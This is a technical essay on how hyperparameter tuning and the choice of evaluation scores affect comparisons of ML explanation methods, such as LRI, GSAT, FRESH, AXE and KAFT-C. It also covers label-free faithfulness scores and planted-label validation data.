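At ρ = 0.3, tuning a method makes a difference, but trying 18 configurations instead of 9 hardly matters. If ρ is zero, tuning doesn't help with any number of configurations, and if ρ is negative, the gradient methods do better without it.

The correlation may also differ between methods. If BernMask's validation score came from the full input, it was the same for every configuration, so BernMask's budget, the largest in the table, gave it no advantage over trying a single configuration. The gains are also relative to an average configuration, and GradGeo's only configuration may be better than the average of all the ways someone could have built it.

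On the two-muon data, LRI-Gaussian's explanation AUC was 10.0 to 14.9 points above that of the better gradient method, depending on the network. With ρ = 0.3, tuning alone would produce a 10-point lead only if LRI-Gaussian's explanation AUC had a standard deviation of about 20 points across its configurations. That seems unlikely, since the one other configuration with published results scored about the same as the tuned ones. On the three-muon data, LRI-Gaussian was ahead by 0.6 and 2.0 points on two networks and behind by 1.3 on the third. A standard deviation of 4 points would be enough for tuning alone to produce the 2.0-point lead, so these results are weak evidence about which method is better.

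The budgets look different if we count training time. On the two-muon data, each configuration of LRI or PointMask needed 300 epochs for each of five seeds. The total was about 18,000 epochs for each version of LRI and 13,500 for PointMask. BernMask-P needed about 6,000, including training the five classifiers it explained.

A version of LRI had the highest explanation AUC in nine of the paper's twelve dataset-network pairs, but LRI-Gaussian alone had it in eight. A reader who credits LRI with nine wins is therefore tuning it, because they have used explanation labels to choose between its versions.

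In one further experiment, Miao and colleagues gave LRI-Gaussian special tuning but did not do the same for GradGeo. LRI-Gaussian can estimate the direction in which a particle was moving, because shifting a detector hit along the particle's track affects the prediction less than shifting it sideways. In the weakest magnetic field tested, its average error was 5.1 degrees, compared with 22.9 for GradGeo and 45 for a random guess. For this test, the researchers set β to 10, ten times the largest value in their grid, removed dropout (a common form of training noise) and trained the selector for 500 epochs with the predictor almost frozen. They don't explain how they chose these values, though they acknowledge that such detailed results need special tuning. GradGeo may well have done worse even with similar tuning.

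### GSAT: explanation labels for one rival

The GSAT comparison used several selection rules. For GNNExplainer, Miao and colleagues chose among 12 combinations of four learning rates and three size penalties. The table shows the rule for each method and the resulting explanation AUCs, alongside the AUCs published in the PGExplainer paper for two of the methods.

| Method | How the settings were chosen | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | BA-2Motifs, earlier paper | Mutag, earlier paper |
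|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | explanation AUC | 67.4 | 62.0 | 74.2 | 72.7 |
| PGExplainer | recommended values | 84.6 | 60.9 | 92.6 | 87.3 |
| GraphMask | recommended values | 92.5 | 62.2 | – | – |
| GSAT | rule not stated | 98.7 | 99.6 | – | – |

A comparison is conservative when only the rival method is tuned with explanation labels. If the rival is GNNExplainer, a user without labels can't expect it to do better than the best configuration found with labels in the same grid. Tuning only the new method with labels proves much less, because that method can win just because its settings were selected using the labels, like the tuned method that scored 88 in the opening example.

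The argument depends on the grid containing good settings. It supports only the claim that GSAT is better than GNNExplainer, not how much better, and it does not make the rival methods comparable with each other. For example, GNNExplainer's one-point lead over PGExplainer on Mutag could easily come from the labels.

It is less clear whether GSAT itself benefited from explanation labels. Miao and colleagues set r, the keep-probability of irrelevant edges, to 0.5 on BA-2Motifs and Mutag and to 0.7 elsewhere. They write that 0.7 generally performs very well, but don't say whether they mean for predictions or explanations. If they chose r by explanation AUC, picking the better of two values would raise that AUC by 0.56 standard deviations on average. This could explain GSAT's 0.3-point lead over DIR on Spurious-Motif at b = 0.5, but not its 37-point lead over the post-hoc methods on Mutag, especially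 as they found GSAT robust for r between 0.5 and 0.9.

Miao and colleagues also took self-explaining models from their best validation epoch but post-hoc explainers from their last. This was a poor choice for PGExplainer and GraphMask on Mutag, where longer training made their explanations worse. So the comparison favoured one post-hoc method by giving it labels and penalised others by training them too long. PGExplainer and GraphMask score higher in the earlier paper, but still well below GSAT.

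Miao and colleagues took more care with DIR. When its recommended value for one setting did not work well on the new networks, they tried eight values. DIR still predicted slightly worse than originally reported, so they also ran GSAT on the network that DIR's developers had used. GSAT was still more accurate, with 53.3% against DIR's 45.5% at b = 0.5.

### Reporting the best test result

Explanation labels may be so scarce that researchers don't want to set any aside for validation. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, faced this problem with methods that select the words supporting a rating in a review. They compared three methods:

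- RNP trains a selector and a predictor together.
- POST-EXP trains selectors for a frozen predictor.
- CAR, their own method, trains selectors to find convincing evidence for each possible rating, including the wrong one.

Each method had three settings: two penalty weights and a target for the share of words to select. Chang and colleagues took five candidate values for each setting, which allows up to 125 combinations. They reported the best test result among the combinations whose selected share was within 2 percentage points of a fixed level, 10% for beer and hotel reviews and 20% for Amazon reviews. They explained that they had too few annotated reviews to split. There were about 200 for each hotel aspect and 100 for the Amazon books.

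The published scores are therefore too high, because a user without explanation labels couldn't have found the best configuration and because part of its advantage is luck. Suppose ten configurations are equally good, and the small test set gives each score an independent error of 2 points. The best one will look about 3 points better than it is. The real inflation would be smaller, because all configurations are tested on the same reviews and share some of the error.

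All three methods had the same advantage, so the comparison is more reliable than the scores themselves. But choosing by test result favours methods whose scores vary a lot between configurations. If method A has an average score of 50 with a standard deviation of 2, and method B has an average of 48 with a standard deviation of 8, the best of ten configurations would score about 53 for A and 60 for B. Yet a user who has to pick a configuration blindly should choose A. The limit on the selected share also matters, because a method that hits the target more often gets more valid tries.

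A test with people gives some independent support. Crowd workers saw only the selected words from 100 other reviews and had to guess the rating and which aspect it was about.

| Aspect of the beer | F1, RNP | F1, CAR | Workers' success, RNP | Workers' success, CAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 56.2 | 59.9 | 54% | 59% |
| Aroma | 57.3 | 40.1 | 57% | 42% |
| Palate | 47.5 | 50.9 | 50% | 68% |

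F1 combines the share of selected words that annotators had marked with the share of marked words that the method found. The two methods rank in the same order on both measures for every aspect. With 100 reviews, the 5-point difference for appearance could easily be due to chance, but the 18-point difference for palate probably isn't.

A researcher can use even a small set of annotations both to choose settings and to measure the result. With the 200 hotel reviews, the researcher can choose settings on 100, measure the result on the other 100, then swap the halves and average the two results. This avoids scores inflated by chance when settings are chosen on the test data, but the average still describes what a user with 100 annotated reviews can expect.

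### Do gradient methods have nothing to tune?

The single configuration for gradient methods in the LRI comparison follows from the claim that they have no settings. In practice, somebody has to make several choices before a gradient becomes an explanation:

| Choice | Some options |
|---|---|
| Where to take the gradient | input features, edges, or the values at an inner layer |
| Baseline input, for Integrated Gradients | zeros or an average input |
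| Smoothing | number of noisy copies and amount of noise |
| Sign | keep it, ignore it, or set negative values to zero |
| Combining several numbers for one point | the largest, the sum, or the length of the vector |
| Turning edge scores into node scores | the average or the largest score of the edges at each node |

GradGeo and GradGAM differ mainly in where they take the gradient. GradGAM had the higher explanation AUC in seven of the twelve pairings of dataset and network in the LRI paper, and GradGeo in the other five. The average gap was 9 points. On the molecules, GradGAM was ahead by 9.9 points with one network and behind by 16.5 with another. Always choosing GradGAM would lose an average of 3.4 points compared with choosing the better method each time. So this choice can matter about as much as a typical hyperparameter.

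Whether such a choice counts as a setting depends on what counts as a separate method. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve explainers, six of which were gradient methods. Two of the six applied the plain gradient, one to nodes and the other to edges, and another two did the same with Integrated Gradients. Another, guided backpropagation, differs from the plain gradient mainly by setting negative gradients to zero during backpropagation. For classifying whole graphs, the combination with the best overall explanation AUC used the plain gradient on edges. Guided backpropagation did best on a dataset where node colours mattered.

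Listing variants as separate methods makes these choices visible, but it can also hide a search over settings. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) proposed FRESH in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. FRESH scores words by a model's gradients or attention weights, keeps the top ones and trains a new predictor on those words alone. They tried 20 configurations of the competing method, RNP, and chose the one with the highest F1 on validation labels. They did not tune FRESH, because it adds no hyperparameters. FRESH still predicted labels better on four of five datasets, which looks like a conservative result because only RNP was tuned.

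But FRESH came in four variants. On short film reviews, the two that used attention had an F1 of 0.81, while the two that used gradients had 0.70 and 0.68. RNP's two variants had 0.71 and 0.74, so the winner depends on how FRESH scores the words. The result was more robust on medical abstracts, where all four variants scored between 0.62 and 0.68 and RNP scored no higher than 0.53. (This F1 measures predictions from the selected words, not agreement with annotators.)

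The same comparison included a method by Bastings and others, which ran on the settings in its developers' code because it supposedly needed no search. Jain and colleagues had replaced the method's original network with BERT, a larger language model. On news articles, the method's F1 ranged from 0.18 to 0.78 across random seeds. The developers' settings may have been wrong for BERT, in which case a short search would have been fairer.

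Evaluation choices can act as tuning too. For each combination of dataset, network and explainer, Longa and colleagues kept only the class with the highest score. When the score is explanation AUC, this selection uses explanation labels. If an explainer's scores for two classes vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 points, keeping the higher one adds 2.8 points on average. This selection also favours explainers that do very well on one class and badly on the other.

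### Reporting more than one number

Since no comparison can be fair in every sense, researchers should report enough for readers to see how much the tuning matters. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the expected best validation score for each number of configurations tried, which matters because the method that scores best after 100 tries may not be the best after five. Jain and colleagues plotted this kind of score against training time for RNP and FRESH.

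For explainers, the curve should use one score to choose the configuration and another to measure its explanations. Sort K configurations from worst to best by the selection score, and let qₖ be the explanation quality of the k-th. If a user draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the best selection score, the expected quality is

Σₖ qₖ · [(k/K)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/K)ⁿ].

The table applies this to the four GSAT variants (with and without the penalty, with and without noise) on the GIN network at b = 0.7.

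| Number of tries | Expected explanation AUC, choosing by accuracy | Expected explanation AUC, choosing by explanation labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| 2 | 66.8 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| 10 | 66.4 | 73.6 |

When the user chooses by accuracy, a longer search first improves the explanations and then makes them worse. With more tries, the user is more likely to find the most accurate variant, which does not have the best explanations. This example is only an illustration because it has just four variants, but the same calculation works for any grid if researchers publish both scores for every configuration.

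Publishing the whole grid also shows the risk of a bad outcome, which the best configuration's score does not show. When Jain and colleagues plotted all 20 RNP configurations on three datasets, many had selected either the entire document or nothing.

A shorter option is to report three results for each method: with default settings, with settings chosen without explanation labels, and with settings chosen using explanation labels, with separate labels kept for the final measurement. The difference between the first two shows whether tuning is worth the user's time. If researchers also report the average over all configurations, they can estimate ρ, which is roughly the gain over that average from tuning without labels divided by the gain from tuning with them. Across the GSAT variants, this gives 5.2/7.5, or about 0.7.

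Recent comparisons still follow different conventions. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used default settings throughout, which is fair only if all the explainers' defaults suit the data equally well. SAEBench (2025) compared types of sparse autoencoder at similar sparsity across its whole grid, so readers can see where the ranking changes.

Researchers in domain generalization, which tries to make models work on data from new sources, faced a similar problem because they had no labelled data from the new source to tune on. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that researchers should clearly mark any result for which they used test data to choose them. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz carefully tuned ordinary training, it did about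 as well as the specialised methods or better.

By that standard, LRI with its grid and selection by validation AUC is a complete method, even if validation AUC is a weak guide to explanation quality. A gradient method is complete once its developers fix the layer, the sign and the way of combining values. GNNExplainer as tuned in the GSAT paper is incomplete for anyone without explanation labels, because its selection rule needs them.

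## Choosing settings by scores computed on the explanation itself

A user without explanation labels can still test an explanation against the model. Most of these tests change the input based on the explanation, then measure how the model's output changes. They work for any feature attribution, including those from gradient methods, which have no prediction score of their own.

### Deletion, insertion and correlation

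A deletion test removes features one after another, starting with the most important, and averages the model's probability for the original class along the way. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so a lower average is better. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the features in the same order, so a higher average is better.

Suppose a model has four features, and the probability of its predicted class is

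0.1 + 0.6 · (A or B is present) + 0.2 · (C is present).

The full input gives 0.9, D has no effect, and either A or B is enough for the 0.6. One setting of an explainer gives A an importance of 4, B 3, C 2, and D 1. Another setting swaps the values for B and C.

With the first setting, the deletions leave probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.35. With the second, they leave 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.45. The first setting therefore scores better on deletion. The second scores better on insertion, where the average is 0.80 for the first setting and 0.85 for the second.

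A third kind of score, faithfulness correlation, also uses the sizes of the importances. It deletes random sets of features and correlates the fall in probability with the total importance of the deleted set. In this example, the result depends on how many features are in each set:

| Score | A, B, C, D | A, C, B, D | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.45 | first |
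| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.85 | second |
| Correlation, one feature at a time | −0.26 | 0.26 | second |
| Correlation, two features at a time | 0.65 | 0.52 | first |

When only one feature is missing, A and B can each replace the other, so only C seems to matter. When two are missing, losing both A and B hurts the prediction most. But A and C are enough to preserve the prediction in full, so neither setting is simply wrong.

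### Stability

A stability score measures how much the explanation changes when the input barely changes. A common version is the largest value of

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over inputs x′ close to x, where e(x) is the explanation of x. Lower values mean a more stable explanation.

Choosing settings by stability alone would favour a LIME kernel so wide that every input gets almost the same explanation. OptiLIME therefore also requires a minimum fit to the model. A stable explanation can also be wrong when the model behaves very differently on two similar inputs.

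### AXE: recovering the prediction from similar cases

Deletion creates inputs unlike any real ones, and the model may treat them strangely. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, proposed a score for tabular data, AXE, that uses only real inputs. An explanation scores well if its top features are enough to work out what the model predicted. For each input, AXE works as follows:

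1. Take the n features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the k inputs in the dataset with the most similar values of those features.
3. Let the model's predictions for those k inputs vote on its prediction for this one.

The score is the share of inputs for which the vote is right. The published algorithm does not explicitly exclude an input from its own neighbours, but users should, because otherwise k = 1 would nearly always give a perfect score.

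In one example, the data form four clusters centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model predicts 1 whenever the first feature is positive. For the input (2, 2), an explanation that ranks the first feature highest scores about 1, because all the neighbours have the same prediction. An explanation that ranks the second feature highest scores about 0.5, because half the neighbours come from the cluster at (−2, 2). A score computed by adding random noise to the top feature is less useful here, because it gives both explanations zero until the noise is wide enough to push the first feature below zero, and by then many of the altered inputs lie where there are no real data.

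Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on ten models built to deceive. These models based their predictions on a protected attribute such as race when given real data, but on a harmless decoy feature when given the artificial samples that LIME or SHAP generates. A good score should rank an explanation that names the protected attribute above one that names the decoy. AXE did so for all ten models. A score based on perturbing the important features failed for three, and one based on perturbing the unimportant features failed for seven. This is good evidence for using AXE as a check against deliberate deception, but weaker evidence for using it in ordinary tuning, because these models were built to exploit the artificial inputs that AXE avoids.

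AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. If postcode closely tracks race, an explanation that names postcode will score almost as well as one that names race. Like EVAL-X, AXE doesn't learn to infer the output from which features were chosen, but an explainer could still raise its score by choosing features that happen to predict correctly. Suppose the model's two predictions are equally common and the data include ten features of pure noise. Each noise feature's neighbours vote correctly about half the time, so at least one of the ten will be right for about 99.9% of inputs. An explainer that named a correct one for each of those inputs would get a nearly perfect score.

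The score for a single input is also coarse. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, with n = 4 and k = 5, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4. Each step of 0.2 is one neighbour out of five.

### Retraining on the selected features

Another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to retrain the model on them. ROAR, a test that Hooker and others proposed in 2019, deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image, retrains the model and treats a large loss of accuracy as a sign of a good explainer. Many popular explainers did no better than a random ranking of the pixels.

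*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) traces much of this result to negative attributions. A pixel can count against the predicted class and still carry a lot of information about the picture. ROAR deletes the most positive pixels first, so the strongly negative ones remain and the retrained model learns from them.

Their alternative, KAFT-C, keeps the top-ranked pixels, deletes the rest and retrains only the model's last layer. It uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, so it is about 100 times faster than full retraining, which makes it practical for choosing explainers. They also ran the reverse test, removing the pixels with the largest attributions of either sign. The final score is the area between the two accuracy curves, and higher is better. The table shows results for two image classifiers trained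 on ImageNet.

| Explainer | ResNet50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Integrated Gradients beat SmoothGrad on one model and lost clearly on the other.

The main evidence for KAFT-C itself is weaker. On three small datasets, it ranked Integrated Gradients above SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad above the plain gradient, as Cai and colleagues expected from theory. But the score is needed because theory can't reliably rank explainers, so agreement with theory is weak evidence that the score works. When Integrated Gradients did badly on SwinT, they blamed the explainer and not the score. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was at fault. Retraining also makes encoding possible again, because the last layer can learn to recognise a class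 from the shape of the region that the explainer kept.

### Automatic search over explainers and settings

Once a user has a score, a computer can search for the explainer and settings that maximise it. AutoXAI, a system from 2022, did this for LIME and SHAP on tabular data. *o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to eleven explainers for text, on the task of matching social media posts with claims that fact-checkers had already examined. The tool uses the scores of earlier configurations to choose what to try next. In one test, it took 14 tries and 0.38 hours to match the result of an exhaustive search, which took 35 tries and 1.11 hours.

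Only half of o-MEGA's score can be computed without explanation labels. That half measures faithfulness by removing the top-ranked words or keeping only those. The other half measures how well the explanation agrees with the words that people had marked in 512 pairs of posts and claims.

| Explainer | Agreement with people | Faithfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.675 | 0.963 | 0.819 |
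| Gradient SHAP | 0.627 | 0.967 | 0.797 |
| Saliency (size of the gradient) | 0.621 | 0.966 | 0.794 |
| LIME | 0.599 | 0.962 | 0.781 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.354 | 0.927 | 0.641 |

Across all eleven explainers, faithfulness varied by only 0.040, while agreement with people varied by 0.321, so the ranking depended mostly on the human labels. Without them, Gradient SHAP would have ranked first by 0.001. o-MEGA is therefore a useful way to apply human labels, but these results give little evidence that a search can work without them.

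The selected method also varied between searches. One exhaustive search chose Saliency, with an average score of 0.784. Another, which treated the two halves of the score as separate goals, chose Occlusion, whose scores of 0.957 and 0.646 average 0.80. Both searches tried 35 configurations, and the paper does not explain why the first missed the better result.

### The scores have settings too

Running a deletion test means deciding how many pixels to remove at a time, what to replace them with, whether to rescale the attributions, and how to reduce the resulting curve to one number. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed how much these choices matter. In a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where lower scores are better, they changed only what replaced the deleted pixels.

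| Explainer | Random noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP (passes the prediction back through the layers) | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Saliency scores best when the replacement is noise, and LRP when it is blurring. Both replacements are common in published work, and nobody can say which is correct without ground-truth explanations.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched 18 combinations of common choices for the one that most favoured each explainer. On a set of chest X-rays, each of the three explainers ranked first under at least one combination. The ranking was harder to manipulate on ImageNet, where Saliency led in every comparison they published, though sometimes only slightly.

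A user who tunes an explainer on such a score has the same problem, even without intending to manipulate anything. Rawal and colleagues describe an extreme case. Suppose the score is the squared error of a linear approximation to the model on inputs with added Gaussian noise. LIME with the same noise then gets the best possible score by definition, so tuning LIME's neighbourhood on this score just reproduces the neighbourhood that someone chose for the score.

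As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the explainers under every reasonable combination of choices and averaging the ranks. LRP averaged 0.29 across the four datasets, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41, where lower is better. The standard deviations were between 0.14 and 0.31, so the first two are practically tied. Averaging makes it harder to pick a setting that gives a preferred result, but it requires 18 evaluations instead of one. Somebody still has to decide which combinations are reasonable, and adding or removing an explainer can change the ranks. On ImageNet, Saliency had the worst average rank despite scoring best in all four comparisons for which the paper gives the scores, so averaging instead of using one standard setting can reverse the conclusion.

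### Testing the tests

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, introduced MetaQuantus, a tool that evaluates the scores themselves without needing true explanations. It checks that a score is resilient to noise, meaning that its results stay about the same under minor disturbances. It also checks that the score reacts to randomness, meaning that its results change when a disturbance is large enough to destroy what the score is supposed to measure. Hedström and colleagues used these checks to choose between scores and to set the scores' own hyperparameters.

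Testing the scores themselves can eliminate bad ones. A deletion test is useless if it gives a random explanation the same result as a real one, or if its ranking changes after a trivial disturbance.

However, a score can pass both checks without measuring the right thing. For example, a score that measures only how smooth a heatmap is would hardly change under slight noise and would change a lot if random pixels replaced the heatmap, but it has nothing to do with what the model relies on. Users also have to decide how large a disturbance counts as minor, which adds another setting to choose.

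### Why faithfulness scores disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that better measurement won't remove most of the disagreement. They write a faithfulness score as

Faith(e) = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω),

where e is the explanation. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, ℓ assesses the model's response to each, and 𝒜 combines the assessments into one number. For deletion, ν removes the top-ranked features, ℓ is the fall in the model's output, and 𝒜 is the mean. For insertion, ν keeps the top-ranked features and ℓ is the output that remains. For faithfulness correlation, ν removes random sets, ℓ records the fall together with the total importance of the set, and 𝒜 is the correlation.

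Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published scores in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. They also proved that, among three common scores, any two can disagree about which explanation of the same prediction is better. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A faithful explanation must make a true claim about the model, but a list of important features doesn't specify what that claim is. The list could mean that the prediction depends on those features or that those features are enough to support it. The two rankings in the four-feature example differ in this way.

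The choice of score should therefore depend on what the explanation is for. Their main case is credit, where US lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing an application. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. A late payment adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method assigns 2 points each to the credit history and the credit use, so a notice with two reasons names the late payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the named reasons. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

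Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, so it isn't a general solution. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open, but they give good reasons to compare the applicant with someone who was only just approved rather than with an ideal customer. The framework therefore narrows the options but doesn't always leave a single score to tune on. It also doesn't cover tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR.

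### Does improving one score improve the others?

If different scores mostly moved together, the choice between them would matter less. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this on chains of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Four of their tests alter the written reasoning:

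- Early Answering cuts it short.
- Adding Mistake inserts an error.
- Filler Token replaces it with meaningless symbols.
- Paraphrasing rewords it, which should leave the answer unchanged.

A fifth test makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one reasoning step at a time and checks whether the answer changes. A sixth compares the input words that matter for the reasoning with those that matter for the answer.

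For each question, the researchers sampled 40 chains of thought, scored them on one test and trained the model to prefer the best to the worst. This preference training raised the targeted score in 29 of 30 configurations, but the other scores improved less reliably. The counts below also include models trained to imitate the best chains.

| Trained on | Measured on | Configurations that improved |
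|---|---|---|
| one of the four alteration tests | another of the four | 45 of 72 and 51 of 72 on two datasets |
| one of the four alteration tests | unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| unlearning | the other five tests | 24 of 30 and 23 of 25 on two datasets |

If improving one score had no effect on another, we would expect the other to improve by chance in about half of the configurations. Among the four alteration tests, training on one improved another only moderately more often than that. Training on Adding Mistake made Paraphrasing worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because Paraphrasing rewards an answer that stays the same, while the other three tests reward an answer that changes.

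Unlearning transferred most consistently, but it took about 20 minutes per example, while Early Answering took 0.04 seconds. Comparing a dozen settings on 100 examples with Unlearning would take more than 16 days on one processor.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about choosing settings, because they changed the model and tuning an explainer does not. Training also optimizes a score much more strongly than picking the best of 12 configurations does. But the practical advice still applies, which is to tune on one score and check the result on another that works differently.

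### A cheaper rule for data attribution

Methods that trace predictions to training examples have a clearer standard of success. If an attribution is right, it should predict what happens when the model trains on different data. The usual score, called the linear datamodeling score (LDS), tests this directly:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output for a test example.
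3. For each subset, add up the attributions of the training examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the sums and the recorded outputs.

Tuning takes a lot of computation because the second step can require training hundreds or thousands of new models to get a reliable score. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* used 50 per experiment. For one method, raising the regularization λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. Tuning λ also explained why TRAK, which compresses gradients to save computing time, had seemed to produce worse attributions when it kept more detail. This happened only when λ was too low.

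In these methods, the influence of training example i on a test prediction is, in one standard form,

−gᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹∇Lᵢ,

where g is the gradient of the model's output for the test example, ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and F summarises the gradients over the training data. Without λ, directions in which F is almost zero can dominate the result.

The paper's rule for choosing λ needs no retraining. It computes

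ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃), with tₖ = gᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏFg,

averages ξ over a set of test examples and picks the λ for which the average is closest to 0.5. For example, suppose F has two directions, with strengths of 1 and 0.0001, and the squared gradient is 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Then ξ is 0.10 at λ = 0, because the weak direction dominates. It rises to 0.52 at λ = 0.007 and to almost 1 at λ = 0.1, where the weak direction hardly counts any more. The rule would choose a value near 0.007.

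The theory only partly supports the rule. The researchers proved that raising λ improves a measure closely related to the LDS as long as ξ is below a threshold, but computing that threshold requires retraining. They used 0.5 instead because it worked in their experiments, and report that 0.4 or 0.6 works about as well. They tested the rule with two attribution methods in six settings each, covering images and music. The chosen λ was generally much better than no regularization and often close to the best value. No simple rule based on the strengths of the directions in F worked consistently.

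This is stronger support than most label-free scores for feature attributions have, because the researchers could check their shortcut against the compute-intensive measurement it was meant to replace. But the rule covers only λ. The number of epochs the model has trained for also had a large effect on the LDS, and users still have no way to choose it without heavy computation.

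## Validation sets with planted or partial explanation labels

A user who has no true explanations for the real data can build other data in which the important features are known, and choose the settings there. The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a dataset that resembles the real one, but whose labels depend only on features that the user has chosen.
2. Train the same type of model on it and check that the model predicts well.
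3. Run the explainer with each candidate setting and compute its explanation AUC.
4. Keep the setting with the highest explanation AUC.
5. Use that setting on the real data without changing it again.

With a self-explaining model, the user has to train a new model for each candidate setting. In both cases, the score in step 3 measures what the user cares about, but on artificial data, so its usefulness depends heavily on how closely the artificial task resembles the real one.

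### Artificial graphs and real molecules

Fully synthetic datasets are the least realistic option. Examples are BA-2Motifs, whose motifs are houses and five-node rings, and Spurious-Motif. The bases in Spurious-Motif are trees, ladders and wheels, which are uninformative at b = 1/3 and increasingly misleading as b rises above that. Such data take almost no effort to generate, but few real graphs have structures like a house attached to a ladder.

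*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) introduces ShapeGGen, a generator of synthetic graphs that lets the user vary graph size, the number of connections per node, the size of the planted motif and whether connected nodes tend to be alike. A user could match these properties to the real data before choosing the explanation method's settings, so that the validation set more closely resembles the application.

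A more realistic validation set keeps real inputs and invents only the labels. To make SynMol, the molecule dataset in the LRI paper, Miao and colleagues took molecules from ZINC, a public chemical database, and labelled a molecule positive if it contained both a carbonyl group and an unbranched alkane. They split the data to balance the numbers of molecules with and without each group. Otherwise, one group might nearly always accompany the other, and a model could ignore one of them. If all four combinations are equally common, a model that detects only one group cannot have a classification AUC above 83. The LRI models built on EGNN scored above 99, so they must have used both groups.

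### Planting a feature in real data

The third option is to add an important feature to real inputs. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that prints a timestamp in the corner of its images. Most cancer cases come from the centre, so a model may learn to rely on the timestamp, but it might also ignore the timestamp and use the medical signs. Adding a timestamp to the cancer images therefore does not create a known explanation.

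Zhou and colleagues therefore change the labels as well. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then alter the input according to the new label, for example by putting a watermark on every positive image. A model that ignores the watermark cannot have an expected accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5 the original picture has no connection with the new label, so any accuracy well above 50% must come from the watermark. (Knockoffs do the reverse, by adding features that are known to be useless.)

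The true explanation can be the absence of a watermark. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model could use only the top edge and classify an image as negative if no watermark is there, so the true explanation for a negative image would be its empty top edge. Zhou and colleagues count an attribution as correct if it falls anywhere a watermark could have appeared. They call this area the joint effective region.

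Their text experiment shows what planted labels can add to validation accuracy. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. They trained two kinds of self-explaining model that select words on these reviews. The setting was the target share of words to select, which was 7%, 9%, 11%, 13% or 15%. Articles made up about 8% of the words.

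All the models were more than 97% accurate, and nearly all selected the articles almost perfectly. The exception was one kind of model at the 7% target, which mostly selected the first few words of each review. It still predicted well because its selections included some articles, and a single article reveals the label. A user could therefore rule out the 7% target by comparing the selections with the planted labels, but not by checking accuracy.

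In a harder version of the test, the articles in one half of each review depended on the label, and those in the other half were decoys, set at random to all "a" or all "the". Accuracy again exceeded 97%, but some models, especially those trained by reinforcement learning, selected decoys and missed informative articles. Decoys make a validation set more useful for tuning because different settings are less likely to tie near a perfect score.

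Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of this kind before applying an explainer to the real model. They proposed it for testing explainers, but one can also use the same data to choose settings.

### Does the ranking of settings transfer?

The procedure assumes that settings that do well on the planted data will also do well on the real data. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, warns that results on data with known explanations do not necessarily generalise to the dataset of interest. The settings need to rank in the same order on both datasets, but their scores can differ. For example, Agarwal and colleagues found explainers more faithful on artificial graphs than on real ones, but this difference would not matter if the same setting were best on both.

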